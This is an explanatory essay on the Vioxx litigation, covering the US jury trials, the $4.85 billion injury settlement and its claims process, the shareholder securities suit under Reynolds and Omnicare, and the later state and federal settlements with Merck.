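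The Australian state-of-the-art defence creates a similar problem at an earlier stage. In theory, the test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. But Jessup found that Merck led the research on its own molecule, so "Merck's own knowledge was the state of scientific knowledge". Peterson argued that VIGOR had revealed the danger in March 2000. The appeal judges replied that VIGOR's meaning was uncertain and that a suspicion strong enough to require a warning was not the same as discovering the defect.

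A court could discourage deliberate ignorance by holding a drug's maker negligent for failing to investigate, without presuming that the untested drug caused an injury. Peterson made this claim too, but Jessup rejected it, partly because he thought it unethical to keep people with arthritis pain on a placebo for a long time. Even if Jessup had accepted it, Peterson would still have had to show that the missing research would have prevented his heart attack.

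## The jury trials and the $4.85 billion settlement

As late as October 2007, Merck said it would fight every Vioxx suit separately. State and federal juries heard about 19 Vioxx cases between the summer of 2005 and the autumn of 2007, and some 26,000 suits were still active. At that pace, trying them all would have taken more than 3,000 years. The early trials still mattered to everyone waiting for one, because they showed what a claim was likely to be worth.

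A claim's expected value is the chance of winning multiplied by the average award that survives appeal. Suppose people with a certain kind of injury win one trial in four, and the winners end up with $800,000 on average. Each claim is then worth $200,000 before costs. If a trial costs the claimant's side $150,000 and the company $500,000, the claimant does better by accepting any offer above $50,000, and the company does better by paying anything below $700,000. The two sides can bargain between those figures once they roughly agree on the odds and the size of awards, but before any trials they can only guess at both. The company also risks attracting many more claims if it pays one claimant well.

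### Humeston's two trials

Frederick Humeston, a postal worker from Idaho, had a heart attack in September 2001 after about two months on Vioxx. His case was the first to reach a jury in New Jersey. After a seven-week trial, the jury found for Merck on 3 November 2005. It decided that Merck had adequately warned doctors of the risks, according to Legal Examiner's *Judge orders new trial for plaintiff in first New Jersey Vioxx trial*.

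Five weeks later the *New England Journal of Medicine* published its notice about the three heart attacks missing from the VIGOR paper. On 17 August 2006 the trial judge, Carol Higbee, threw out Merck's win and ordered a new trial. She relied on new depositions (testimony under oath outside court) and on what the journal had published, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Merck suffers setbacks*. Humeston's lawyers had argued that Merck withheld evidence showing it knew Vioxx could raise heart attack risk in less than 18 months, according to JURIST's *New Jersey judge vacates Merck Vioxx trial win* (2006).

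That point mattered a great deal to a man who had taken the drug for two months, since Merck maintained that the risk began only after 18 months. The three heart attacks were weaker grounds for a new trial because they had been in public FDA documents since February 2001. The more important new evidence was about what Merck's staff had known and when.

Merck disagreed with the order. One of its lawyers, Ted Mayer, said the first trial had shown that Merck behaved appropriately and that Vioxx was "in no way related" to the heart attack, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Weighing Options After Legal Setbacks in Vioxx Cases* (2006).

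In 2007 a second jury found for Humeston and awarded him compensatory and punitive damages. His medical history had not changed, but the jurors were different and the evidence about Merck's candour was more damaging to the company. Two verdicts are not enough to determine which of those differences changed the outcome.

### The first federal trial

Merck lost its first win over Humeston because of evidence that had emerged in another case, *Plunkett v. Merck*, the first federal Vioxx trial. Judge Fallon held it in Houston because Hurricane Katrina had driven his court out of New Orleans. The plaintiff blamed Vioxx for the death of a man named Irvin. On 21 November 2005 lawyers questioned Gregory Curfman, the journal's executive editor, under oath. HealthDay (2005) reported that the July 2000 memorandum about the omitted heart attacks came to light during the questioning. Eric Topol, the cardiologist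 who also testified for the New Jersey patients, called Merck's conduct "appalling" and "repulsive". The journal published its notice on 8 December. The trial ended four days later without a verdict because the jurors could not agree.

Fallon tried the case again in New Orleans in February 2006. By then the journal's criticism was public, and the court had released an email in which Curfman told the VIGOR paper's lead author that the paper had not mentioned any reporting deadline. Merck's lawyers planned to show that the company had run VIGOR "the right way". But their main argument, according to Insurance Journal's *Vioxx Federal Retrial Could Turn on Medical Journal Critique of Study* (2006), was that Vioxx had nothing to do with the death, since Irvin already had clogged arteries and a blood clot. Merck won the retrial. The journal's notice helped Humeston get a second trial, but it was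 not enough to win a case in which the jury doubted that the drug was the cause.

### Barnett and the $50 million heart attack

Gerald Barnett, a retired FBI agent from South Carolina, took Vioxx for about two and a half years to treat neck and back pain. He had a heart attack in September 2002, at 58. On the day Higbee ordered Humeston's new trial, a New Orleans jury awarded Barnett $50 million in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages.

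The jury found that Merck had negligently failed to warn Barnett's doctors and that Vioxx had contributed to his injuries. It also found, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that Merck had concealed information about the drug's risks from those doctors.

Fallon accepted these findings as reasonable but rejected the sum. Within two weeks he called the compensation "grossly excessive" and ordered a new trial on damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Orders New Trial on $50 Million Award in Vioxx Case* (2006). In June 2007 he changed the order to let Barnett choose between a new trial and accepting $600,000 in compensation and $1 million in punitive damages, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*. Fallon found no fault with the punitive award, but he reasoned that the compensation was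 too high because Barnett was retired and so had lost no wages, and had gone back to golf and to dancing the Carolina shag.

The ruling helped both sides estimate what claims were worth. It suggested that a court might value a non-fatal heart attack at hundreds of thousands of dollars rather than tens of millions, even when the claimant had used Vioxx for a long time, had a sympathetic history and had won a finding of concealment.

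### Eleven wins in sixteen

*Consent versus Closure* (Erichson and Zipursky, 2011) counts 18 plaintiffs whose claims went to trial before the settlement. Merck won 11 of the 16 claims that reached a lasting verdict and lost five: Ernst, Garza, McDarby, Barnett and Humeston. The other two plaintiffs had a joint trial that ended in a mistrial. Newspapers gave slightly different tallies of Merck's wins, such as 12 of 17 or 10 of 15. A case like Humeston's, which Merck first won and then lost, can be counted in more than one way.

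Long use and good health did not reliably predict which plaintiffs won. Barnett had taken Vioxx for years, but Humeston had taken it for two months and Garza for 25 days, and Garza had already had a heart attack. Doubt about whether Vioxx caused the injury seems to have decided more cases. Thomas Girardi, a lawyer with more than 800 Vioxx clients, said that many had earlier medical problems that made causation hard to prove, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck's Vioxx tactic pays off*. The clearest example is the jury that heard McDarby's and Cona's claims together, which had the same evidence about Merck for both men but found that Vioxx had injured only one of them.

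Jurors who blamed the drug tended to be angry with Merck, and all five winning plaintiffs received punitive damages. A plaintiff could therefore expect either nothing or a very large award from a jury, but judges later took most of that money away. Juries awarded Ernst, Garza, McDarby and Barnett a total of about $350 million, and the courts left about $6 million of it in place. Humeston's second verdict was the only winning one that the courts did not cut.

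Erichson and Zipursky infer that a plaintiff's chance of winning was less than one in three, and about one in six after appeals. They write that both sides "undoubtedly knew" this when they negotiated, but the lawyers could only have predicted the appeal rulings in Ernst, Garza and McDarby, which came in May 2008, six months after the November 2007 agreement.

The first figure is also imprecise. Five wins in 16 is 31%, but with so few verdicts the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 56%. That interval assumes the cases were a random sample, but lawyers and judges had chosen several of them for trial. The trials narrowed the range of plausible settlement prices a good deal without establishing a precise one.

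### Why the two sides settled in 2007

Mark Lanier, who represented Carol Ernst, more or less predicted Merck's strategy in 2005. According to *Merck's $4.8 billion Vioxx settlement* (Parloff, 2007), he told a reporter that he would advise the company to "hang tough" until the time limits for new suits had passed and then settle everything at once. By Merck's calculation, those limits had passed in 42 states by 30 September 2007, three years after the withdrawal. The day before the settlement became public, Fallon ruled that it was too late to file new claims in all but a few thinly populated places. Merck could now make an offer without attracting many new claimants.

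The claimants' lawyers had their own reason to settle quickly. The US Supreme Court looked likely to take up *Wyeth v. Levine*, and many of the lawyers feared, wrongly as it turned out, that the ruling would leave their clients with nothing.

Three judges also urged the parties to begin settlement talks in December 2006, and the negotiators met more than fifty times. They signed the agreement at five in the morning on 9 November 2007, after working through the night in New Orleans.

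### The three tests

Merck agreed to put $4.85 billion into a fund, with $4 billion for heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths and $850 million for strokes. The agreement (Merck, 2007) states that the company does not admit fault and that claimants do not concede their cases lacked merit. Only people who had already sued, or who had agreed with Merck to postpone suing, could take part.

The deal would take effect only if 85% of eligible claimants joined. Merck applied that threshold separately to people with heart attacks, people with strokes, the families of people who had died, and people who had taken Vioxx for more than a year. Without these thresholds, Merck might have paid billions to settle the weakest claims while the strongest went on to trial.

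Each claimant then had to pass three tests, which the agreement called gates.

1. **Injury:** a heart attack, a sudden cardiac death or an ischaemic stroke, the kind that a blocked vessel causes. Strokes from bleeding and temporary "mini-strokes" did not qualify.
2. **Duration:** at least 30 Vioxx pills received within the 60 days before the event.
3. **Proximity:** enough pills, close enough to the event, to presume that the person had taken Vioxx in the 14 days before it.

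These requirements were much easier to meet than the ones claimants faced in court. Someone with a month's supply could qualify, although Merck had long maintained that the danger began only after 18 months of use. The list of injuries included sudden cardiac death, which Ernst's widow could not prove Vioxx had caused in her husband's case. Claimants did not have to show that the drug had doubled the risk, or that a doctor would have heeded a better warning.

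The programme was stricter about evidence. Claimants needed medical and pharmacy records from the time, and a statement that a doctor wrote years later was not enough. BrownGreer, the law firm that ran the programme, gave its final figures at a hearing in *In re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2010). Of the 48,362 claims reviewed, 33,075 passed all three tests and 15,287 failed.

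Fewer than half of the successful claims, 14,705, met the agreement's exact terms when BrownGreer first reviewed them. A committee of three Merck representatives and three claimants' representatives, and then Merck, could let in claims that fell slightly short, and they let in 18,314. Admitting these claims cost Merck nothing, because the fund was a fixed sum and each extra claimant reduced everyone else's payment. It also reduced the number of people who might have gone back to court.

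### From points to dollars

BrownGreer gave each claim that passed a score in points. Claimants got more points for a more serious injury and longer use, and fewer if they were older. Reviewers then adjusted the total for how steadily the person had taken Vioxx in the year before the event and for the date they had started, presumably because the label was weaker before April 2002. Finally, they subtracted points for other risk factors, such as diabetes, excess weight or a family history of heart disease. Each payment was the claimant's points multiplied by the value of one point, which depended on the total points of all claimants in the same fund.

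| | Heart attacks and sudden deaths | Strokes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims reviewed | 30,499 | 17,863 |
| Claims that passed | 20,611 | 12,464 |
| Value of one point | $1,865.01 | $1,833.32 |
| Average payment | $186,825 | $61,165 |
| Highest payment | $1,795,072 | $1,191,090 |

The averages leave out about 2,300 people with very few points, who received less than $5,000 each on average.

A hypothetical man of 61 had a heart attack on 1 March 2003 and sued in 2005. A cardiologist's note from his hospital stay records the heart attack, so he passes the injury test. His pharmacy gave him 30 tablets on 5 January and another 30 on 6 February, both within the 60 days before the heart attack, so he has twice the number he needs. At one tablet a day, the second packet would have lasted until 7 March, so he was presumably still taking Vioxx when he fell ill.

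Suppose his age, injury and length of use earn him 200 points, and his diabetes and weight take away half. At $1,865.01 a point, the remaining 100 points would bring him $186,501, almost exactly the average. A cut of that size would not be unusual. When medical records were missing, BrownGreer applied the average cut for people with similar injuries and ages, which was almost 55% for heart attacks.

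This method came close to proportional compensation, because payments rose when Vioxx was a more likely cause of the injury and fell when other causes were more likely. But if Vioxx multiplied existing risks, a diabetic's heart attack was just as likely to be due to the drug as anyone else's, so the cuts for risk factors are questionable. They make more sense as an estimate of what juries would have done, since Merck had won many of its trials by pointing to such risks.

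### Who was paid, and what the lawyers took

By 2010 about 99.9% of eligible claimants had enrolled, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana. Of the 49,893 people in the programme, about a third received nothing. The other 32,886 received a total of $4,353,152,064, an average of about $132,400 each.

Lawyers' fees came out of these payments. Many claimants had agreed to give their lawyers a third of any award, and some had agreed to 40% or 50%. In August 2008 Fallon capped the fees at 32% plus reasonable costs. He reasoned that the lawyers no longer had to prepare thousands of separate trials, and wrote in an order of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana that such economies of scale "must cut both ways". He also noted that many claimants were old, ill and in a poor position to bargain. At the cap, the hypothetical man would pay his lawyer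 about $59,700 and keep about $126,800, before costs and any debts to his health insurers.

The cap still allowed the lawyers more than $1.55 billion in total. A group of them objected, and Fallon appointed a university law clinic to argue for the claimants, because the claimants' own lawyers had an opposing interest in the fees. He kept the cap but allowed exceptions in rare cases. He later set aside 6.5% of the settlement, or $315.25 million, for the lawyers who had done the shared work of gathering evidence and trying the test cases (Fallon, 2011, *In Re Vioxx Products Liability Litigation*). That money came out of the other lawyers' fees and did not reduce what claimants received.

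### Lawyers who had to recommend the deal

A private settlement, unlike a class action, binds only the people who accept it. Merck knew the risks from the experience of Wyeth, a drug company that had tried to settle the claims over its diet drug fen-phen through a class action in 1999. Far more people claimed than Wyeth had expected, many others left the class to sue separately, and the company spent years making further deals.

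Merck protected itself with two conditions on the claimants' lawyers. A lawyer who enrolled even one client had to recommend the deal to every eligible client. If a client refused, the lawyer had to withdraw from that client's case, as far as professional ethics rules allowed. Merck could reject all of a lawyer's clients if the lawyer did not comply.

Erichson and Zipursky argue that these terms made it practically impossible for clients to say no. A client who refused would lose her lawyer, and every other lawyer with Vioxx experience would probably have agreed to the same terms. They note that Merck made its deal with law firms, although the claims belonged to the clients. In their view, such a settlement is legitimate only if each claimant really consents, and ending the whole dispute at once is desirable but not essential. Erichson had advised lawyers in the Vioxx settlement and several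 similar ones.

The best argument for the two conditions is that they got claimants more money. Merck would pay more to end the litigation than for a settlement that left the most expensive claims unresolved. In 2010, the American Law Institute proposed instead that clients could agree in advance to accept any settlement that a large majority of them voted for. Burch (2012) gives the idea qualified support, but Erichson and Zipursky also object to it, because a client who has agreed in advance can't turn down the actual offer.

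Other defenders looked only at the money. Overlawyered (2008), a blog, started from an average value of $3.5 million a case and argued that appeals and a Supreme Court ruling for the drug companies might reduce it by as much as 95 to 99%, to between $35,000 and $175,000. The average heart attack payment would then be slightly better than a trial. The blog overestimated Merck's prospects in the Supreme Court but correctly predicted that most of the big verdicts would shrink or disappear.

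The deal was probably better than a trial for most claimants, but some had unusually strong cases, so giving every client the same advice was not justified. A lawyer with 2,000 clients could hardly tell one of them to hold out if that might shut the other 1,999 out of the fund. The nearly complete enrolment is therefore poor evidence that claimants were satisfied, since people with no realistic alternative would have enrolled too. The four separate 85% thresholds already gave Merck some protection against losing the strongest cases, but they would still have allowed thousands of people to refuse, and Merck evidently wanted more certainty.

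### A fifth of the feared price

Merck's shares rose about 2% on news of the settlement. The $4.85 billion was less than two years of Vioxx sales, at $2.5 billion a year, and about nine months of the company's profit. Including the cost of fighting the suits, Merck's total bill was almost $7 billion, according to California Healthline's *Merck Reaches $4.85B Vioxx Settlement To End Thousands of Lawsuits*.

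Analysts' early estimates of Merck's liability ran as high as $50 billion, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Vioxx Lawsuits for $4.85 Billion Without Admitting Fault*, and $25 billion was a common upper figure. Richard Nagareda, a law professor who studied mass settlements, credited Merck's "tough trial strategy" and Fallon's management of the cases for the much smaller settlement. In Vanderbilt Law School's *Mass Torts in a World of Settlement author Richard Nagareda comments*, he said the trials had given a much more accurate picture of what the claims were worth.

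The jury trials showed what the claims were worth in court, not how much harm the drug did. David Graham of the FDA told the Senate that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths, as Erichson and Zipursky note. The settlement fund paid about 20,500 claims, some for injuries that would have happened without the drug. Even if the lower estimate is right, most of the people Vioxx injured received nothing from the settlement, perhaps because they never sued or had no records. A company expecting the same outcome would have to weigh a $7 billion bill, due several years later, against more than five years of sales.

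### What nobody had to decide

The settlement ended nearly all the American injury suits without a ruling on whether Merck had misled doctors. Juries that considered its conduct had disagreed. Humeston's first jury found the warnings adequate, while Barnett's found that Merck had concealed the risk. The settlement programme did not consider the question. BrownGreer checked only pills, dates and diagnoses, so a claimant whose doctor had known about VIGOR could be paid as much as one whose doctor had never heard of it.

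On the day of the settlement announcement, the public-health blog The Pump Handle (2007) called for the judge to press both sides to release the relevant documents, because such agreements often keep them confidential. The trials had already made many of Merck's emails and sales instructions public. If Merck had settled in 2005, before the first jury trials, doctors and later courts might have seen far fewer of them.

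The agreement did not cover people who blamed Vioxx for other kinds of injury, claimants in other countries, or the insurers and state governments that had paid for the drug. It also did not cover Merck's shareholders, who had lost money and did not have to prove that Vioxx had caused anyone's heart attack.

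## The shareholder suit and the government cases: when a favourable account is a false statement

Merck's shareholders, unlike the injured patients, had to show that Merck had meant to deceive people about Vioxx or had been reckless about deceiving them. They did not have to show that the drug had caused any heart attacks. Stanley Chesler, the federal judge in New Jersey who handled the shareholder suits, wrote in *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation* (2015) that the case was "solely about" how the company and its scientists had spoken about Vioxx in public, not whether it was a good drug or whether Merck had tested it properly.

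### What the shareholders had to prove

In August 2011 Chesler, in *In re Merck & Co., Inc. Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*, listed the six elements of securities fraud.

1. **A material misrepresentation or omission.** The company said something untrue, or left out a fact that investors needed in order not to be misled, and the matter was important enough to affect a reasonable investor's view of the shares.
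2. **Scienter.** The speaker intended to deceive or was reckless about it. Recklessness here means "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates an obvious danger of misleading investors, so carelessness is not enough.
3. **A connection with buying or selling shares.**
4. **Reliance.** The investor acted on the deception.
5. **Economic loss.**
6. **Loss causation.** The investor lost money because of the deception and not for some other reason.

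American securities law does not require a company to publish everything it knows, but when a company raises a subject, what it says must be true and complete enough not to mislead. Merck could have left the heart safety of Vioxx out of its press releases. Once it praised the drug's safety, it owed investors an account that met that standard.

The shareholders could use the fraud-on-the-market theory to establish reliance, so they did not have to show that each of them had read Merck's statements. New Jersey's highest court had refused to let the union health fund use that theory.

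### An opinion that nobody could disprove

The naproxen hypothesis was hard to challenge as false because Merck mostly presented it as an interpretation. Nobody had shown that naproxen did not protect the heart, and Merck could still point out in 2015 that scientists disagreed about it. Even if the hypothesis was wrong, Merck's scientists might have believed it. Under a 1991 Supreme Court ruling, *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg*, shareholders who attack an opinion have to show both that the speaker did not hold it and that it misled them about its subject. The federal appeals court that covers New Jersey had been more generous to shareholders, accepting claims about opinions that lacked a reasonable basis.

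Merck also argued that investors already knew about the risk. It had published the heart attack result and had admitted in March 2000 that no earlier study had shown such an effect from naproxen. Journalists and stock analysts had reported that the naproxen hypothesis was unproven. Merck said that its preference for one explanation could not have affected the share price if the market already knew both.

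Chesler replied that investors knew Vioxx might be dangerous and were weighing the probability, while Merck kept assuring them that the danger was small. Suppose a company's shares are worth $80 if its main drug is safe and $60 if it is not. Investors who put the chance of danger at 40% will pay $72. If the company persuades them that the chance is only 20%, they will pay $76. If the company had no good grounds for its reassurance, they have paid $4 too much per share, even though the company never hid the risk.

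### When the two years began

The suit nearly failed over whether it had been filed in time. Shareholders must sue within two years of "the discovery of the facts constituting the violation" and within five years of the violation itself. These shareholders sued on 6 November 2003, so Merck argued that they should have discovered the alleged fraud before 6 November 2001. It relied mainly on the FDA's warning letter, which became public on 21 September 2001, and on the injury suits that followed. Merck's shares fell 6.6% over several days after the letter's release but recovered by 1 October.

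Chesler agreed with Merck in 2007 and dismissed the case. An appeals court reversed him, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *Merck & Co., Inc., et al. v. Reynolds et al* (2010) settled the question in the shareholders' favour. The two-year limit for suing starts when the investor discovers the facts of the violation, or when a reasonably diligent investor would have, whichever comes first. The justices quoted an English judge of 1885, who said a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and held that those facts include scienter, a culpable state of mind.

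Merck wanted the period to begin earlier, when an investor has enough reason for suspicion to start investigating. The justices rejected this because a suspicious investor may need months or years to find evidence of intent. Under Merck's rule, a company that kept its intentions secret for two years could escape a suit. All nine agreed that the investors had sued in time. Justices Scalia and Thomas would have started the period even later, only when the investors actually learned of the fraud.

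The FDA's letter did not start the limitations period because, in the justices' view, it showed "little or nothing" about whether Merck had put forward the naproxen hypothesis dishonestly. The FDA had called the hypothesis a possible explanation and had criticized Merck for omitting the alternative. An investor who read the letter would have learned that Merck's promotion was one-sided, but not what Merck's scientists believed. The early injury suits added only general accusations. Scolnick's email calling the heart events "mechanism based" became public only when the *Wall Street Journal* quoted it on 1 November 2004.

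Merck was in the awkward position of denying any fraud while arguing that investors should have spotted one by the autumn of 2001. Lawyers often argue in the alternative like this. Under the ruling, a regulator's public criticism of a misleading statement does not necessarily protect the company from later suits over it. The five-year limit on filing suit still protects the company, however well it has hidden its motives.

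### Which statements survived in 2011

Back in New Jersey, Merck asked Chesler to dismiss the case on other grounds. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud. Chesler sorted Merck's statements by date and looked at most of them again in 2015, when he had the evidence from both sides.

| Merck's statements | 2011, on the complaint | 2015, on the evidence |
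|---|---|---|
| Before VIGOR: praise for the drug's safety, and lists of common side effects such as nausea | Allowed | Dropped |
| After VIGOR: naproxen was the likely explanation, other trials showed no sign of danger, and Vioxx was safe for the heart | Allowed | Left for a jury, with one exception |
| Day of withdrawal: the new results were "totally unexpected" | Dropped | Not at issue |

The claim based on the remark about unexpected results failed because the remark was immaterial. Merck was withdrawing one of its best-selling drugs that day, and no investor would have cared much whether its chief executive was truly surprised. Chesler also doubted that accurate reports of past Vioxx sales could count as fraud.

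Merck argued that its early concerns about clotting were immaterial too, because they were not proof that Vioxx caused heart attacks. Chesler rejected this, relying on *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano*, a Supreme Court ruling from earlier in 2011. The maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, had not disclosed reports that some users had lost their sense of smell. The justices held that such reports can matter to investors even if they are too few to be statistically significant. A lack of statistical significance therefore does not excuse a company from disclosing a risk, although it may still be relevant to whether the company acted in good faith.

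The complaint named more than twenty executives and directors, but Chesler let the fraud claim continue only against Merck, Scolnick and Reicin, a co-author of the VIGOR paper. He dismissed it against the others, including Gilmartin, the chief executive, and Anstice, the head of sales. The shareholders had argued that men in their positions must have known about the evidence against the naproxen hypothesis, but the law requires specific facts about what each person knew. This rule protects executives from being held liable just because of their jobs, but it also makes a manager who never puts a doubt in writing safer than a scientist who does.

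### Three falls in the share price

To connect their losses to the deception, the shareholders pointed to three occasions when bad news about Vioxx came out and the shares fell.

In October 2003 reports appeared of a study that Merck had paid for. Researchers at Brigham and Women's Hospital had examined the records of more than 50,000 older patients and found more heart attacks among people on Vioxx. Merck's shares fell by almost 7% on 22 October and by another 2% on 30 October. Merck blamed the first fall on a cut in its earnings forecast the same day, and Chesler left that question for later. The shares fell by 27%, from $45.07 to $33, on 30 September 2004, when Merck withdrew the drug. They fell by another 9.7% on 1 November 2004, after the *Wall Street Journal* published the internal emails.

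In 2011 Chesler accepted the first two occasions but not the third. Vioxx was already off the market by November, so hopes for its sales could no longer be inflating the share price. Investors learned something new about Merck's managers from the emails, but the suit concerned false statements about Vioxx rather than the management's honesty. The shareholders therefore got no separate damages from the documents that most strongly suggested deception, though those documents remained important evidence of scienter.

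### What the evidence showed by 2015

The evidence against Merck's early statements was weaker than the complaint made it appear. According to the complaint, a Merck analysis of February 1998 had found that women on Vioxx had more than twice as many serious heart and circulatory events as women on a placebo. But Chesler found in 2015 that most of the Vioxx trials in that analysis were still blinded, so the women counted as Vioxx patients included some who were taking other painkillers or a placebo. Merck's analyst had compared this mixed group with women on a placebo in trials of Fosamax, the company's osteoporosis drug. He thought the difference arose because some of the women in the Fosamax trials had unusually few such events.

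The shareholders then argued that Merck had been reckless to praise the drug's safety without testing FitzGerald's clotting hypothesis. They cited a case against Bristol-Myers Squibb, which had listed the common side effects of a blood-pressure drug without mentioning angioedema, a dangerous swelling. In one of that company's trials, African-American women on the drug had over ten times as many cases as those on the comparison drug. Chesler rejected the analogy because Bristol-Myers had seen patients harmed, while Merck before VIGOR had only urine tests and a hypothesis. He added that securities law governs what a company says and leaves the FDA to judge whether its research is adequate. Shareholders, like injured patients, therefore have little recourse against a company that fails to run a trial.

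After VIGOR, Merck had to explain a large difference in heart attacks between patients on Vioxx and those on naproxen. An early draft of its press release of 27 March 2000 said it was "unclear" whether the result reflected harm from Vioxx or protection from naproxen. A later draft said "we believe" that naproxen was responsible and Vioxx was not. The published version did not mention possible harm from Vioxx.

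The drafts are stronger evidence about framing than Scolnick's private emails, because they concern the exact words Merck gave the public, but they do not prove dishonesty on their own. Merck said its scientists had spent the 18 days after seeing the VIGOR data looking for other explanations. They had reviewed the earlier trials and partly unblinded two Alzheimer's trials, and they said they had found no sign that Vioxx raised the risk. Such a review may well make people more confident. But Reicin had heard that those trials were too small to detect a heart risk, and the search for evidence in favour of naproxen had produced little. Three days before the press release, FitzGerald sent Merck a study in which no individual painkiller of this type had a significant effect on heart attacks, though naproxen "looked best".

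Merck's advisers continued to object to the naproxen explanation. Carlo Patrono, an outside consultant, said the difference between Vioxx and naproxen would be implausibly large even if the comparison drug had been aspirin. Scolnick and Reicin received a summary of his comments the day after the press release. At an October 2000 meeting that Reicin attended, FitzGerald said the effect was twice what he would expect if naproxen worked like aspirin. Another adviser, John Oates, suggested that naproxen might be protecting patients while Vioxx harmed them. The VIGOR paper, published the next month, gave naproxen as the explanation for the difference.

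Chesler called the evidence about Merck's state of mind "in a word, mixed". He found that a reasonable jury could decide either way and left the decision to a jury, without finding that anyone had committed fraud.

The exception was Scolnick's remark to Bloomberg News in December 2001 that Merck would do more research to be "100 percent sure" of the drug's safety, and would publish whatever it found. The shareholders called this misleading because Merck dropped its planned heart trial, VALOR, on 26 March 2002. Merck's scientists had worried about giving Vioxx to such vulnerable patients. They also noted that everyone in the trial would be taking aspirin, which would have made it a poor test of FitzGerald's hypothesis. Chesler ruled that a later change of plan does not make an earlier statement false.

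### Omnicare and one sentence of Scolnick's

Seven weeks before that decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. et al. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) set out when an honest opinion can mislead. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed it was complying with the law. It argued that a sincere opinion cannot mislead anyone because it describes only the speaker's own mind.

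The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an opinion may imply facts about "the inquiry the issuer conducted or the knowledge it had". The opinion is misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. For instance, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful may imply that it has asked a lawyer.

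The law firm White & Case stressed the test's limits in a note for clients. An opinion is not misleading merely because the company left out a fact on the other side, since investors understand that opinions involve "a weighing of competing facts". Investors also have to read the opinion together with any hedges and disclaimers around it. An investor who sues has to identify the particular facts the company should have disclosed.

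Chesler applied this reasoning to Scolnick's comments in a *New York Times* article of 9 October 2001. Scolnick said VIGOR could mean either that naproxen lowered the heart attack rate or that Vioxx raised it. He called protection by naproxen "the likeliest interpretation of the data".

He may well have believed this. He had written in February that he was no longer worried, though in November he told a colleague that he became "more nervous" as he got more data. Under *Omnicare*, the statement could still be misleading even if he was sincere. "Likeliest" implies that Merck had compared the evidence for the two explanations and found more for naproxen. Readers did not know that no trial had tested naproxen's effect on the heart, that Merck's own consultants thought the effect too large, or that Scolnick had told Gilmartin in January it was impossible to be certain. The FDA had also just reprimanded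 Merck for its one-sided account. Chesler concluded that a jury could find the opinion did not fairly match what Merck knew.

The FDA's warning letter was now evidence against Merck, although in *Reynolds* it had given investors too little information about the company's intentions. The two uses of the letter are consistent because, although investors could not learn from it what Merck believed, Scolnick spoke after the FDA had warned Merck that the evidence did not justify its confidence.

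Even so, Chesler's choice of this sentence as one of the "starkest examples" is debatable. Scolnick had named both explanations, unlike Merck's press release of March 2000, and he had some evidence for his view, including naproxen's effect on platelets. Chesler had a better example in Scolnick's statement to stock analysts in December 2000 that the heart results were "unambiguously" due to naproxen. The shareholders had left that statement out of their complaint, so it could be used only as evidence of his state of mind.

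*Omnicare* dealt with a part of securities law that does not require scienter, which means misleading investors knowingly or recklessly. Chesler used the case as a guide to what an opinion implies, and the shareholders would still have had to prove scienter against Merck. Merck could have kept its opinion and avoided most of the difficulty by adding a sentence saying that no study had tested whether naproxen prevents heart attacks, and that some of its advisers thought the difference was too large for naproxen alone to explain.

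### The settlement with shareholders

In January 2016, with a trial approaching, Merck agreed to pay shareholders $830 million, plus lawyers' fees, without admitting wrongdoing, so no jury decided whether its favourable account of Vioxx was a false statement. The $830 million was roughly 3% of the about $27 billion in value that Merck's shares lost on the day the drug was withdrawn.

The comparison makes the settlement look smaller than it was. Because the drug was dangerous, shareholders would eventually have suffered much of the loss even if Merck had described the risk honestly. They could recover only the amount by which false reassurance had raised the price they paid. Once Chesler had dropped the statements from before VIGOR, shareholders could no longer base their damages on the claim that Vioxx should never have gone on sale. Their experts argued instead that an honest account after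 VIGOR would have led to a withdrawal or a warning severe enough to end most sales. Merck disputed this, and its position had some support because Vioxx still sold well after the much milder label of April 2002.

### The states' consent judgment of 2008

State governments could act against deceptive advertising without proving that Vioxx had injured anyone. In May 2008 Merck agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $58 million to 29 states and the District of Columbia, which had accused it of hiding the drug's heart risk in its marketing. The agreement was a consent judgment, a settlement that a court can enforce as its own order.

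Merck agreed to submit new television advertisements for its drugs to the FDA before broadcasting them, and to delay advertising a new painkiller to consumers if the FDA recommended a delay. It also promised not to use scientific data deceptively when marketing to doctors. It agreed to stop ghostwriting journal articles and to name as authors only people who had contributed substantially to the work.

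The authorship rule addressed papers like the one on ADVANTAGE, whose first author said that Merck had written the first draft. It would have done less about the VIGOR paper, which named its two Merck authors, because an honest list of authors does not prevent a reversed ratio or a missing count. The promise about scientific data came closer to preventing those problems, but it covered marketing and did not define what counts as deceptive when every number is correct.

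### The plea and civil settlement of 2011

The federal government's case ended in November 2011, when Merck agreed to pay $950 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Pharmaceutical Company Merck Sharp & Dohme to Pay Nearly One Billion* gives the exact breakdown of that sum.

| Part | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fine | $321,636,000 | Promoting Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use |
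| Civil payment to the federal government | $426,389,000 | Allegations about the same promotion and about statements on heart safety |
| Civil payment to the states | $201,975,000 | The same allegations, as they affected state Medicaid programmes |

Merck pleaded guilty to one misdemeanour, introducing a misbranded drug into interstate commerce. It had promoted Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis for nearly three years before the FDA approved that use in April 2002. A manufacturer may not promote a drug for an unapproved use, although doctors may prescribe it for one.

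The plea did not cover Merck's statements about heart attacks. This kind of misdemeanour does not require proof of intent, so prosecutors did not have to show what anyone at Merck believed about naproxen. A felony charge would have required proof that Merck meant to defraud or mislead, and would have led to the same argument over mixed evidence that Chesler faced in the shareholder suit.

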